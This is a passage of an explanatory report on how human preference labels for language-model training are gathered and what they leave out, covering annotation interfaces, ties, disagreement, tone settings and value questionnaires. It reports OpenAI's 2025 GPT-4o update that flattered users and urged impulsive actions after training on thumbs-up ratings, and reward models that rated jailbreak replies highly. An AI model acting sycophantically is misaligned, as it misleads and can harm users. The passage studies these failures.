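Training on all four votes pushes the score gap towards 1.10. If the company takes a majority vote first, the data contain only a win for A, and the penalty keeps falling as the gap grows, from 0.69 to 0.29 to 0.05. A three-to-one split is then recorded in the same way as a unanimous vote. Even with all the votes, the score doesn't distinguish between three-quarters of people firmly preferring A and everyone leaning towards A but wavering.

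Once trained, the reward model can score drafts that no person has read, so Maria's click very slightly affects the tone of messages that other people send to their sisters.

### Why developers keep the question simple

One advantage of such a crude question is that it asks for something people can do. Lambert says a core intuition of the field is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Maria doesn't need to be a gifted letter writer to see that the news comes too late in draft B.

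Annotators also don't need a shared scale to make comparisons. One annotator's 4 out of 5 may be another's 3, and an annotator who has just read ten terrible answers may become generous. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) describes an experiment in which 15 art experts rated paintings from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs. The researchers gave the experts a preview before the rating task so they could get a feel for the scale, but the comparison task didn't need one.

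The same experiment shows that comparisons aren't always quicker. The experts' median times ranged from 12 to 46 seconds per painting for ratings, and from 21 to 28 seconds per pair for comparisons. But the ratings took about 7 hours in total and the comparisons about 108, because there are many more pairs than paintings. A hundred paintings can make 4,950 pairs. Developers of language models mostly avoid this problem because they need only a few answers to each prompt and rely on the reward model to generalise across prompts.

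Annotators can compare short examples very quickly. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip using 900 comparisons of video clips, which took less than an hour, or about four seconds each. Comparing two long essays takes much longer, and companies have to pay annotators for their work. Lambert describes a contract of around $500,000 as a smaller one. A richer question that doubled the time per answer would roughly halve the number of answers a company could afford.

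Using more annotators also helps cancel out mistakes. If each annotator is right 75% of the time and they err independently, a majority vote of three is right about 84% of the time. This works for questions with a right answer, such as which reply gives the correct dose of a drug, but does little for matters of taste, such as the choice between Maria's two drafts.

### Changing the screen

Researchers have tried to improve almost every step that Maria went through. The PRISM dataset, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, changed who chooses the prompt and what the record includes about the person. Its 1,500 participants came from 75 countries. They first filled in a survey and wrote briefly, in their own words, about their values and how an AI system should behave. They then talked with AI models about subjects they chose. Several models answered the opening message, and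 participants scored each answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models and links each score to the profile of the person who gave it.

Researchers using the dataset can look up who disliked an answer, which is impossible when only the majority vote is kept. The sliders again make scores hard to compare between people, since one person's 70 may be another's 50, but each person's scores for answers to the same message are still easy to compare. The models in the dataset are long out of date, but the written profiles are less dated.

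**Splitting answers into claims.** Shi and colleagues built DxHF to make answers easier for annotators to read. A language model breaks both answers into single claims. For example, "Mum can't manage the stairs, and there's a place free at a home near you" would become two claims. A second model estimates how relevant each claim is to the user's question, and the screen shows the less relevant ones in paler grey. Lines connect similar claims in the two answers. The annotator can still read the original texts and can open or close the list of claims.

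Shi and colleagues tested DxHF on 160 people recruited online. Each judged five pairs of answers with DxHF and five on a plain two-answer screen. They chose the "correct" answer 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% without it, a gain of 4.7 points, or only about 38 more correct answers out of 800. Random guessing would score 50%, so accuracy was low even on the plain screen. Among the 138 participants who were less than fully certain, the gain was 6.4 points. DxHF took 18 seconds longer per comparison on average. The study used only ten pairs of texts, which the researchers chose to be similar in length and to need no specialist knowledge.

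The bigger problem is that the study counted answers as correct when they matched earlier popular choices, taken from a dataset of human preferences that Anthropic published. A participant who sided with a minority for good reasons was therefore marked wrong. The study shows that DxHF brings people closer to what others chose, and Shi and colleagues report that answers varied less and moved towards the consensus. This is useful if the plain screen made people miss things, but harmful if the models that split and shade the claims are steering everyone in the same direction, a risk that the researchers acknowledge.

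They also say that DxHF doesn't suit judgements of tone, style or coherence. For example, Maria's two drafts both include the claims that the mother can't live alone and that the family needs to talk, so their lists of claims would be almost identical and wouldn't show the difference that decided her choice.

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool meant to get more labels from each decision. It displays all the sampled behaviours of a simulated robot in a circular chart that places similar ones together. The user selects two groups of video clips and says which is better. The program then draws pairs from the two groups, so preferring a group of five clips to a group of three yields five labels.

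Ten people who worked with reinforcement learning spent 21 minutes with this tool and 21 minutes with ordinary pairs, teaching the one-legged robot to move to the right. They produced 86.7% more preferences with groups, and their error rate was 10.8%, against 12.8% with pairs. The researchers could identify errors because they had told participants which movements were better and could calculate the true score. The robots trained on group comparisons did better in seven of the ten cases, but the difference was not statistically significant in such a small sample.

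The 86.7% is too high as a measure of the extra judgement involved, because many of the additional labels are for pairs that nobody compared individually. Participants also found the tool harder to use and more tiring than comparing pairs, even though they were experts with half an hour of training. The researchers recommend it for well-trained users and for fewer than 200 behaviours at a time. It probably wouldn't suit Maria's work, because a person can take in a group of short clips almost at a glance but has to read five letters one after another.

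A tool can also ask for several judgements on each pair instead of a single winner. In *The urban right to AI* (2026), a study of public space design, 18 participants from diverse backgrounds, including people with disabilities, compared images using sliders. Each slider covered one criterion and ran from −1 (left image) to +1 (right image). Six sliders at once tired people and made the tool harder to use, so the researchers showed three at a time, chosen at random. This worked better, and participants made 42,235 comparisons in total. Random selection spreads the work, but no single response covers every criterion.

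### "No difference" and "cannot say"

The broadest comparison of answer formats appeared in October 2026, though its authors wrote it in 2022. Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, had 360 people use one of six formats to improve either summaries of news articles or the colours of photographs. After each answer, a program proposed new versions based on what the person had said so far. Participants could stop once they were satisfied, after a few compulsory rounds, and the task ended after 20 rounds at the latest. The formats were:

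- a slider for one item;
- a choice between two items, with a way to say that they were equal;
- several items, each with its own slider;
- a ranked list without ties;
- a ranked list with ties;
- a ranked list with ties in which people also placed the items on a scale from "terrible" to "excellent".

All six had an "I don't know" option.

The single slider did worst. People needed more rounds with it and spent longer on each item than with pairs. Pairs gave the fastest decisions. Lists took longer per round, but no longer per item than pairs, so a person who judged a list provided more information for the same effort per item. Ou and colleagues recommend the ranked list with a scale. Their figures support this for the photographs, but for the summaries the format's lead over the other list formats was too small to distinguish from chance.

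People who had to rank a list without ties ticked "I don't know" much more often than those who could rank two items equally. For the summaries, they did so about six times as often, according to the fitted statistical model. Presumably many of them thought the items were equally good. So if a screen has an "I don't know" button but no button for a tie, the count of "I don't know" answers will include ties.

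The middle of a slider is also ambiguous, because someone who reads the data later can't tell whether a 50 means "average" or "no idea". Among people using formats that had no way to record a tie, Ou and colleagues found no significant difference between leaving the slider in the middle and ticking "I don't know", but the test was too weak to show that people treat the two as the same. The researchers advise giving "no difference" and "cannot say" separate buttons.

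The distinction between a tie and "can't tell" is older than language-model training. Shi describes 2017 experiments with video clips in which annotators pressed the left or right key to choose a clip, the up key for a tie and the down key for "can't tell". For Maria, "No difference" would mean that the blunt draft and the gentle one are equally good, while "Cannot say" might mean that the answer depends on the sister, whom she has never met.

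Recording ties and "I don't know" answers has no effect on training unless the training program can use them. Ou and colleagues discarded both, because their method couldn't represent a tie and they didn't want to train on made-up rankings. The Bradley–Terry model could easily handle both by counting a tie as half a win for each response and leaving out pairs the annotator couldn't judge. A tie between Maria's two drafts would then pull their scores together, and "cannot say" would leave them unchanged.

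## What a label leaves out

When Maria picks the blunt draft, the tool stores "A is better". It would store the same thing if she had barely preferred A, or if she had been thinking of her own brother instead of the stranger's sister. Often this does no harm, but that depends on how someone later uses the label.

### The reason

Suppose three annotators all pick the blunt draft. Maria picks it because the news comes first, another because it is short, and the third because the gentle draft promises a visit that the stranger never mentioned. The company gets three identical labels. Then the model writes a short letter that leaves the news until the last line and a long one that opens with it. The annotators would disagree about which is better, but the reward model has to score both letters without any record of the annotators' reasons.

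Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call preference a "thin" concept because it carries no reasons. They argue that without reasons, a model is unlikely to extend someone's preferences to new options in ways the person would endorse. Developers can partly make up for this with more data, if they think to collect the right comparisons. For example, enough comparisons between short letters that hide the news and long ones that don't would show which feature matters to most people.

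A thumbs-up is even harder to interpret, because the person may be approving of the advice, the tone or an opening compliment. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that had made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had, among other changes, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, and that users' feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies.

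Before the launch, OpenAI tested the new version with a small number of users. Their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between replies and usage all seemed good, but some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI relied on the user data, finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. The model had been trained partly on thumbs ratings, so a test that also relied partly on them was a poor check, because the ratings did not record why people approved.

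It is unclear how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. OpenAI called its assessment early, and it had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. OpenAI had admitted in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it focused too much on short-term feedback, and it planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A user may give a thumbs up to a response that calls quitting her job a brave idea and change her mind within a month, but the dataset will still contain the thumbs up.

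### How strongly people feel

Suppose a company asks users to compare a frank answer with a gentle one. The frank answer is slightly better for 60% of them, say +1 against 0, but it badly hurts the other 40%, at −9 against 0. If everyone answers honestly, the frank answer wins 60% of the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model, which turns choices into scores, gives it a lead of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. But its average effect is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−9) = −3. Training on these labels will make the model give more frank answers, although they do more harm than good.

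Better statistics can't fix this, because situations that call for opposite decisions can produce the same data. If the frank answer were only slightly worse for the 40%, at −0.1, its average effect would be +0.56, and everyone would click exactly as before.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved a general version of this in *Distributional Preference Learning*. No method that uses only comparisons can always recover which option is better on average, even with unlimited comparisons of every pair. They trace the problem to hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's answers but isn't in the data that the reward model receives. Here the hidden context is whether a person belongs to the 60% or the 40%. In their example, most customers of an assistant for college applicants come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme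 for low-income students, so training teaches the assistant to mention it less. This saves the majority a little reading, but poorer students miss information they need to pay for college.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also worked out that a reward model trained on labels from different people ranks answers by Borda count, an old voting rule, instead of averaging. An answer's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins, on average, against the other answers. With only two answers, the one the larger group prefers ranks higher, however mild that group's preference.

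Comparing more answers can reveal some of the strength of people's preferences. If eight clumsy drafts are added to the example, the 60% rank the frank draft first, the gentle one second and the clumsy ones below. The 40% rank the gentle draft first and the frank one last, below even the clumsy ones. The frank draft now wins 60% of its comparisons and the gentle one 93%, so the gentle draft gets the higher score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that treats training as a kind of voting, describes this as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support. Critics of the rule complain that it gives bland answers an advantage over distinctive ones.

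The outcome is fragile, though:

- **Majority votes.** Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training. The frank draft then wins all nine of its contests by 60 to 40 and comes out on top again.
- **Near-copies.** If the eight extra drafts were near-copies of the gentle one, the frank draft would still win 60% of its comparisons, but each gentle draft would win only about 49%. Halpern and colleagues point out that models often produce many versions of the same answer, so scores can depend on accidents of sampling.
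- **Pretending.** Suppose the 40% really ranked the frank draft second. Honest answers would give it 96% against 93% for the gentle draft. By claiming to like it least, they can make the gentle draft win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have this incentive to misreport.

Later training can also magnify small differences in score, as Halpern and colleagues note. In the standard formula, a setting called β controls how hard training pushes the model towards high-scoring answers. If the model at first gives the frank and the gentle answer equally often, and the frank one scores 0.41 higher, training makes the model give the frank one 60% of the time when β is 1, 88% when β is 5 and 98% when β is 10.

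The frank answer is an extreme case. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that labels rank answers by average benefit if people's deviations from the average follow the same pattern for every answer. That may be roughly true of two versions of a recipe, but it fails here because the gentle answer affects everyone equally and the frank one affects people very differently. Siththaranjan and colleagues also think that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so giving extreme feelings little weight is not always bad.

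Asking people how much better or worse an answer is helps only if they use the scale consistently. In this example they don't have to be very consistent. The average is negative whenever the harm to the 40% is greater than 1.5, so their −9 could be almost a sixfold exaggeration and the average would still be negative. If they had marked −2, a little exaggeration would be enough to reverse the result. Adding up the numbers also assumes that one person's 9 is comparable with another's 1, and philosophers and economists disagree about whether it is.

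### Doubt, ties and incomparability

Suppose Maria has to choose a nursing home for her father. One is ten minutes from her flat, but its doors are locked. The other is three hours away, but has a garden he could walk into whenever he liked. The first would let her see him every day, and the second would give him more of the independence she cares about. She can't say that either is better. Then the nearby home cuts its fee by £50 a month, and she still can't say which is better. If the two homes had been exactly equal to her, the discount would have settled the matter, so they weren't equal.

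Philosophers call this the small improvement test. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) uses it to identify options that are "incommensurable", meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. This report calls such options "incomparable".

The test doesn't separate incomparability from doubt. Maria may hesitate only because she doesn't know how the staff treat people, and £50 wouldn't settle that either. It takes another question to tell these apart:

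| What Maria thinks | Would £50 off settle it? | Would more facts settle it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The homes are equally good | Yes | Only if they revealed a difference |
| She doesn't know enough | Probably not | Probably |
| The homes are incomparable | No | No |

Some philosophers deny that cases like those in the last row exist and hold that every hard choice is hard because the chooser lacks knowledge. Wang disagrees, using Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Even if the student had known exactly how much he could contribute to the war and how miserable his mother would be without him, the choice would still seem hard.

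Wang gives the example of someone who books a trip to Lisbon instead of Barcelona. The person may prefer Lisbon, may have found the two cities incomparable and picked one arbitrarily, or may have started out torn and come to prefer Lisbon by thinking it over. A forced choice records the same label in all three cases. Asking again on another day wouldn't do much to distinguish them, since people may waver in any of them.

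A system that treats incomparable options as equal will let small differences decide between them. If an assistant scored Maria's two homes the same, the £50 discount would lead it to choose the home with locked doors. Wang suggests giving an assistant several scoring models that assign slightly different weights to the person's values, and treating a choice as hard when the models rank the options differently. The assistant could then leave the decision to Maria. Wang hasn't tested the idea.

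A simpler idea is to add an "incomparable" button next to "equal". Wang doubts that this would work for large numbers of people, because the distinction takes careful thought, and a small panel of experts wouldn't be representative. That is a good objection to the button, but people can answer the questions in the table without understanding the distinction. Maria can say whether £50 would make up her mind. She may find it harder to predict whether more facts would, and extra questions take time, so an interface could reserve these questions for decisions as important as hers.

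### The situation judged

A label answers a particular question about a particular example, and the reward model then applies that answer to other examples. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that annotators usually judge how good something is of its kind, such as how well a reply follows instructions, rather than what would be best for the user overall. In their hypothetical example, a company asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Their answers are good evidence of what people would enjoy, but not of whether the model should write such stories, because the question didn't mention the law or the writers.

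Siththaranjan and colleagues measured what can happen when labels don't record which question people answered. They used a dataset that Anthropic published in 2022, in which annotators chose the more helpful reply in one part and the more harmless reply in another. They trained one reward model on each part and a third on both together, with no record of which question each label answered. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an AI system into giving harmful replies. The model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 52% of the prompts, compared with 4% for the model trained on the harmlessness labels and 25% for the combined model. These were small experiments with reward models from 2023, and current systems have many other safeguards.

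The same thing can happen without a mix-up in the data. Maria judged her two drafts as messages to a sister who had to make a decision soon. If the reward model learns from her label that bad news should be blunt, it may give high scores to a blunt letter giving a widow news she can do nothing about.

### The person judging

Maria reads the drafts after three years of emails from a clinic, and an annotator whose parents are young and healthy may judge them differently. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) tried to record such differences with a method they call reflexive annotating, in which annotators say which parts of their background shaped a judgement.

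In one study, 30 crowd workers recruited through Prolific first described their ethnicity, gender and ability, and how these had helped or hindered them in life. They then rated the fairness of two adverts, one for a secretary job and one for a beauty product. Finally, they highlighted the passages they found fair or unfair, tagged each with one or more parts of their identity, such as class, religion or native language, and explained how these had affected their view. The task took 32 minutes on average, and five people gave an interview afterwards.

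The answers included details that a label or a fixed profile would miss. One woman linked her reaction to the job advert to her gender and her reaction to the beauty advert to her ethnicity. A list of her demographics would include both facts but would not show which one she linked to which reaction. Another woman called the job advert "very fair", then noticed while reflecting that it required native English speakers and so might exclude fluent bilingual people. Some participants pointed out the limits of their own view, including a white man who said he occasionally found it difficult to relate to the experiences of ethnic minorities.

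It was also uncomfortable for some participants. One man found it emotional to revisit childhood memories, and a white woman felt guilty about her advantages. Another woman was uneasy about sharing personal details until she heard that Prolific wouldn't pass on her data. Some people wrote almost nothing, and one man's whole explanation was "Women". The tags weren't reliable either. A woman who argued that the beauty advert excluded people on low incomes tagged the passage with her gender.

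Crowd workers in the study were able to give this kind of account, but there was no comparison group, so the woman who changed her mind about the job advert might have done so on any second reading. The question "How did my social identity shape this perception?" also assumes that it did. People readily construct answers to unfamiliar questions, so some may have looked for a connection because they were asked for one. Arzberger and colleagues didn't train a model on the answers, so it is still unknown whether these records would improve one.

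### Disagreement between people

Dropping an outvoted annotator's label makes sense only if that person misread the example. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) tried to check this in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* using HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three crowd workers had labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that justified their choice.

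Annotators disagreed on 950 posts in the test set. For 405 of these, they all saw some harm but disagreed on whether the post was hateful or merely offensive. Muhumuza and colleagues compared the words that pairs of annotators had highlighted in such posts. Among pairs who had chosen different labels, 73% had highlighted substantially overlapping words, and some had highlighted exactly the same ones. They seem to have noticed the same insult but drawn the line between "offensive" and "hate" in different places.

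This makes careless reading less likely, but doesn't rule it out. The 73% includes pairs who shared only 30% of the words that either had highlighted, and two people can easily both mark the only insult in a short post. The researchers acknowledge that three annotators per post are too few to separate real differences in judgement from mistakes. The same words also led people to different labels, so highlighting, which gives only part of a person's reason, may explain little about their choice.

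The labelling form can also make people seem to disagree more than they do. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, Öhman and Koufakou (2026) had three research assistants label the emotions in 1,677 sentences of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. For each sentence, the assistants could pick up to three of eight emotions or write in their own. For one sentence, one assistant picked anticipation and fear, while another left the main field empty and wrote in "pessimism". These readings are similar, but written answers fall outside the fixed list the researchers used to train models. The third assistant labelled only 184 sentences. If her blanks count as "no emotion", her agreement with the first assistant is about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the sentences she did label, it is 0.39.

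Keeping the vote shares, such as "two thirds hate speech, one third offensive", is better than keeping only the winner, but vote shares don't show why people disagreed. Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, found that similar amounts of disagreement can come from different processes. People may read a passage differently, use a category more or less broadly, or skip the question. They may also agree that a character is afraid but disagree about how much.

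### Can preferences stand in for values?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the name "preferentist" for approaches that treat preferences as the basis of alignment. Applied to training on labels, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People mostly choose the option that fits their values better.
2. One score per answer can represent their choices, apart from random slips.
3. When people choose differently, combining their choices gives a fair picture of the group.
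4. What people choose in the examples carries over to the cases in which others will use the model.
5. So a model that scores well on these choices will mostly act in line with people's values.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can accept much of the first premise, since they too think that people construct preferences from their values. They reject the second as a general claim because some options are incomparable. Someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a secure life without political freedom may have no ranking for a score to represent. They dispute the third, arguing that a model trained on annotators' combined judgements will almost certainly cause harm if most of those annotators are insensitive to certain forms of discrimination. They doubt the fourth because people judge examples in one context, and their preferences change with context and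 over time.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept training on scores for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or doing maths homework, where people usually know how to weigh cost against quality or speed against comfort. For a general assistant, they would have the people affected negotiate and agree on standards for the role, such as what makes a good assistant, and would make those standards the target instead of preferences. Preferences would then be information about the standards and about each user. A good assistant would recognise that Maria's choice of nursing home is hard, help her understand it and leave the decision to her.

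Wang shares their doubts about the second premise but not their solution, because standards for a role can also conflict. A good assistant should presumably be both honest and kind, and sometimes neither a blunt letter nor a gentle one combines the two better than the other. Wang also expects preference data to remain important, because it is plentiful and the alternatives rely more on experts, which makes them less democratic.

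The strength of the argument depends on the use. If annotators choose between two replies that give different doses of a drug, and they know the right dose, all four premises are roughly true. The third premise fails in the example of the frank answer, and the second fails in the nursing home example. People now ask assistants both kinds of question, often in the same conversation, so a developer can't rely on the task staying narrow.

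Defenders of simple labels can reply that many uses need only a ranking. A program that shows a user the best of sixteen generated pictures doesn't need a record of why people like it or how much. Richer records also take more time to collect and reduce privacy. Reflexive annotating took about 16 minutes per text, including the introduction, and at £9 an hour each participant cost about £4.80 for two judgements. It would also give the company a file that links people's views on discrimination to their ethnicity, religion or disability. These are strong reasons not to collect such records for every label, but weaker reasons not to collect them for a small sample or for examples on which annotators disagree.

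Another reply is that models don't have to learn averages, and several methods keep people's differences:

- *MiCRo* (2025) replaces the single reward function with several, one for each hidden group of people, and weights them according to the prompt.
- *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses a method that gives each annotator a personal mix of a few shared reward functions. Once the shared functions are in place, a new person's mix takes only a few comparisons to learn.
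- Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, group labels by the reasons or values behind them and train a model to give reliable probabilities for each group. It predicted subjective judgements better than existing methods on several datasets. Grouping by reasons works only if someone has recorded the reasons or can infer them.
- Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to give each answer a range of possible scores. On the mixed helpfulness and harmlessness labels, they then judged each answer by the bottom of its range. The share of jailbreaks in which the harmful reply scored higher fell from 25% for the ordinary model to 13%, with only a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

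Muhumuza and colleagues are less hopeful. They trained one model on majority labels, one on vote shares and one with a separate output for each annotator. The first two were right about 80% of the time on posts where annotators had agreed and 58% where they hadn't. The third was right on 55% of the disputed posts. The researchers conclude that the remedy has to come earlier, in the design of the annotation task. But their accuracy figures treat only one label per post as correct. If people in general are evenly split on a post, the majority among three annotators is a matter of chance, and no model can predict it well. Low confidence is the right result for a post that divides people, and the models that kept more of the disagreement were less confident when they got a hate-or-offensive post wrong. Average confidence on those errors was 71% for the majority-label model, 65% for the vote-share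 model and 50% for the model with separate outputs.

None of these methods can recover strength of feeling from clicks on a single pair of answers, because a −9 and a −0.1 produce the same clicks. A model may also learn that most readers slightly prefer a frank answer to a gentle one, while some can't bear the frank one. Developers still have to decide which answer it should give a reader it knows nothing about. Judging each answer by the low end of its range of scores would favour the gentle one here, but as a general policy it would also hold back useful answers that upset only a few people.

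## Settings, questionnaires and written instructions

If users can say in advance how they want to hear bad news, developers don't have to guess. Chatbots offer menus of tones and text boxes for standing instructions, and researchers have tried short questionnaires about people's values. People usually fill these in alone, before a problem has come up, and the assistant then applies their answers to situations they hadn't thought of.

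### Tone settings

A ChatGPT user can pick a base style, which OpenAI calls a personality, from seven options: a neutral default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. In December 2025 the company added controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists. According to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*, users can set each one to "more", "less" or "default". The seven styles and four three-way controls make 7 × 3⁴ = 567 combinations, few enough that ten yes-or-no answers could single out any one of them.

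A menu suits people who don't know what they could ask for, because it lists the options. OpenAI also shows how each personality would reply to the same prompts. In one, a user worries because someone read their message an hour ago and hasn't replied. The Efficient sample includes "One hour without a reply is not unusual." The Friendly sample compares the worry to poking a loose tooth. Maria doesn't need to know anything about language models to see which she would rather read.

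She will still have trouble setting ChatGPT to write messages that are both short and frank. Efficient is the concise style and Candid is the honest one, and she can pick only one. Candid also comes with encouragement, which she may not want. Turning down the warmth won't shorten the messages, because OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* defines less warmth as a more neutral tone at the same length.

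The personality affects how ChatGPT talks to Maria, but not necessarily the emails it drafts for her, which follow her instructions and the context. It also applies to all her chats, so she can't set it to be frank about work and gentle after her father has had a fall. She can ask for gentleness in that conversation, if she thinks of it. A saved memory can also weaken the setting. If she told ChatGPT during a bad week that she needed kinder replies, and it stored the remark, she may get softer replies from Candid months later without knowing why.

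None of the 567 combinations lets Maria say anything about her father's independence or her brother. OpenAI notes that a personality doesn't change what ChatGPT can or cannot do, so she has to record that value and that boundary somewhere else.

### Asking about values

Psychologists have long used questionnaires to find out what people value. The best-known version of Schwartz's theory has ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for the people close to you) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). Schwartz arranges them in a circle. People who care about one value tend to care about its neighbours too, while values on opposite sides often conflict. Self-direction, for example, lies roughly opposite security, conformity and tradition.

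Schwartz's first survey listed more than fifty items, such as "freedom", and people rated each one as a guiding principle in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). His later Portrait Values Questionnaire instead describes people, such as someone who thinks it important to make his own decisions and not depend on others, and respondents rate on a six-point scale how much each person is like them. The European Social Survey uses 21 such portraits. Portraits suit non-experts well because they can say whether a person sounds like them without thinking about "values" in the abstract.

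Schwartz asks for ratings, but an earlier survey by the psychologist Milton Rokeach had people rank lists of 18 values. The two methods can give different pictures of the same person. Suppose Maria and a colleague rate four of the values, with 6 for "very much like me" and 1 for "not like me at all":

| | Self-direction | Security | Benevolence | Achievement | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
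| Maria's ratings | 6 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Her colleague's ratings | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Either one, minus the average | +1 | 0 | +1 | −2 | 0 |
| Maria's ranking | 2nd | 3rd | 1st | 4th | |

The ratings show that self-direction and benevolence matter equally to Maria, whereas the ranking forces her to put one of them first. The ranking also hides how far achievement is behind the rest. But people who rate can call nearly everything important, and then their answers don't show what they would give up. Ranking prevents this, but it also makes values look opposed, since one can move up only if another moves down.

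Like annotators' scores, these ratings are hard to compare between people. The usual remedy is to subtract each person's average, which makes Maria's and her colleague's ratings identical. That is right if the colleague just tends to give low ratings, and wrong if he cares less about all four. A ranking doesn't distinguish these cases either.

Even a perfect questionnaire wouldn't tell an assistant whether to suggest a camera in Maria's father's kitchen. Self-direction in the portraits means running your own life, but the camera would watch her father, not her. Her concern for him counts as benevolence, which favours the camera if she is thinking of his falls and counts against it if she is thinking of his dignity. The decision also depends on how often he falls, what he thinks of cameras and whether a neighbour could check on him.

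Research on behaviour supports this doubt. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier studies found only modest links between people's values and their behaviour. General moral values also predicted everyday behaviour less well than values tied to a specific context. A few general questions leave particular cases open, but a questionnaire that asked about cameras directly would also have to ask about car keys, stairlifts, pill boxes and everything else that might come up.

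### Changing a model with a few answers

Long questionnaires also put people off. *Choice Vectors* (Watson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions of a tool for personalising a language model. The first was a long survey, which users found demanding, and they didn't like giving sensitive details for no clear purpose. The second was a chat, and about 20% of users lost interest after a few exchanges. The third showed pairs of statements, such as "Keep communication casual and friendly" and "Maintain professional distance", and users picked the one they preferred. In a pilot, 20 people each answered about ten pairs, usually within three minutes.

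The researchers then changed the model's style by steering, which means altering a model's internal activity while it writes instead of retraining it. They asked several participants for two or three texts they liked and two or three they disliked. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed these texts and calculated the difference in activity between the liked and disliked ones. Adding this difference while the model writes pushes its style towards the liked texts. Between 70% and 85% of participants felt the steered text was closer to their stated preference.

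With 20 people, that is at most 17. Watson and colleagues also describe the steering as coming from the sample texts, not the ten choices, so the result is weak evidence of how well the choices capture a person. The models, GPT-2 and a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, were small and old even then.

The paired statements also do not account for context. Maria is casual with her father's carers but reserved with the clinic's billing office, so either statement would be wrong for one of them. Watson and colleagues let a few advanced users draw a diagram linking each preference to the contexts in which it held. They liked seeing how the system weighed their views, but the researchers judged the diagram too time-consuming for casual use.

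VISTA, the system that Xu and colleagues built, works from survey answers. Their main test used the World Values Survey, a large international study, with 5,652 respondents from the US and the UK. Each had answered about 130 questions on subjects such as religion, politics and immigration, which the researchers turned into choices between statements like "religion is important in my life" and its opposite. The system works in three steps:

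1. One network turns a person's answers into 32 numbers, with an estimate of how uncertain each number is.
2. A second network turns the 32 numbers into a steering signal for a language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which itself stays unchanged.
3. The steered model answers other survey questions, and the researchers check whether it picks what the person picked.

The researchers trained VISTA on most of the respondents and tested it on 848 others:

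| What the language model had to go on | Answers that matched the person's |
| --- | --- |
| The person's own profile | 64.9% |
| The average person's profile | 63.3% |
| Another respondent's profile | 62.6% |
| The person's answers, written into the prompt | 62.3% |

The model was 1.6 percentage points more accurate with information about the individual than with information about the average person. On questions that divided people, the gain was 3.6 points, but the model was still right only 55.5% of the time.

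Much of the loss seems to happen between the profile and the language model. The first network, predicting the missing answers by itself, got 78.9% right. With no information about the individual, it still got 72.7% right, almost eight points more than the language model got with the full profile. A developer who only wanted to predict survey answers would do better without the language model. The reason to steer one is that it can also write, but the gain there was small too. In a test with 686 Americans from another survey, a second language model judged that the steered model's short texts took the person's side 1.2 points more often than texts steered by an average profile.

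Xu and colleagues found that people don't need to fill in the whole questionnaire. VISTA chooses each question by how much the answer should improve the predictions, and it stops when the remaining questions are expected to add little. On average it asked about 8 of 131 questions and kept 94% of the gain from asking all 131. But the differences they report between methods imply that the whole gain in this test was only about three percentage points, which partly explains why eight questions did nearly as well as 131.

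People with unusual views have the most to gain from such a system, since a standard model already suits the majority fairly well. On the World Values Survey, steering raised the model's accuracy on minority answers by 6.4 points, but only to 40.7%. On the other survey, which covered opinions about medicine, science and risk, accuracy on minority answers reached 24.4%. Nearly all the questions had two options, so random guessing would have done better. Xu and colleagues caution that survey answers aren't behaviour, and they don't know whether a profile like this would help a model with a concrete dilemma like the kitchen camera. They think that personalisation shouldn't apply to facts or safety, and that it may reinforce people's existing views, including harmful ones.

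### Written instructions

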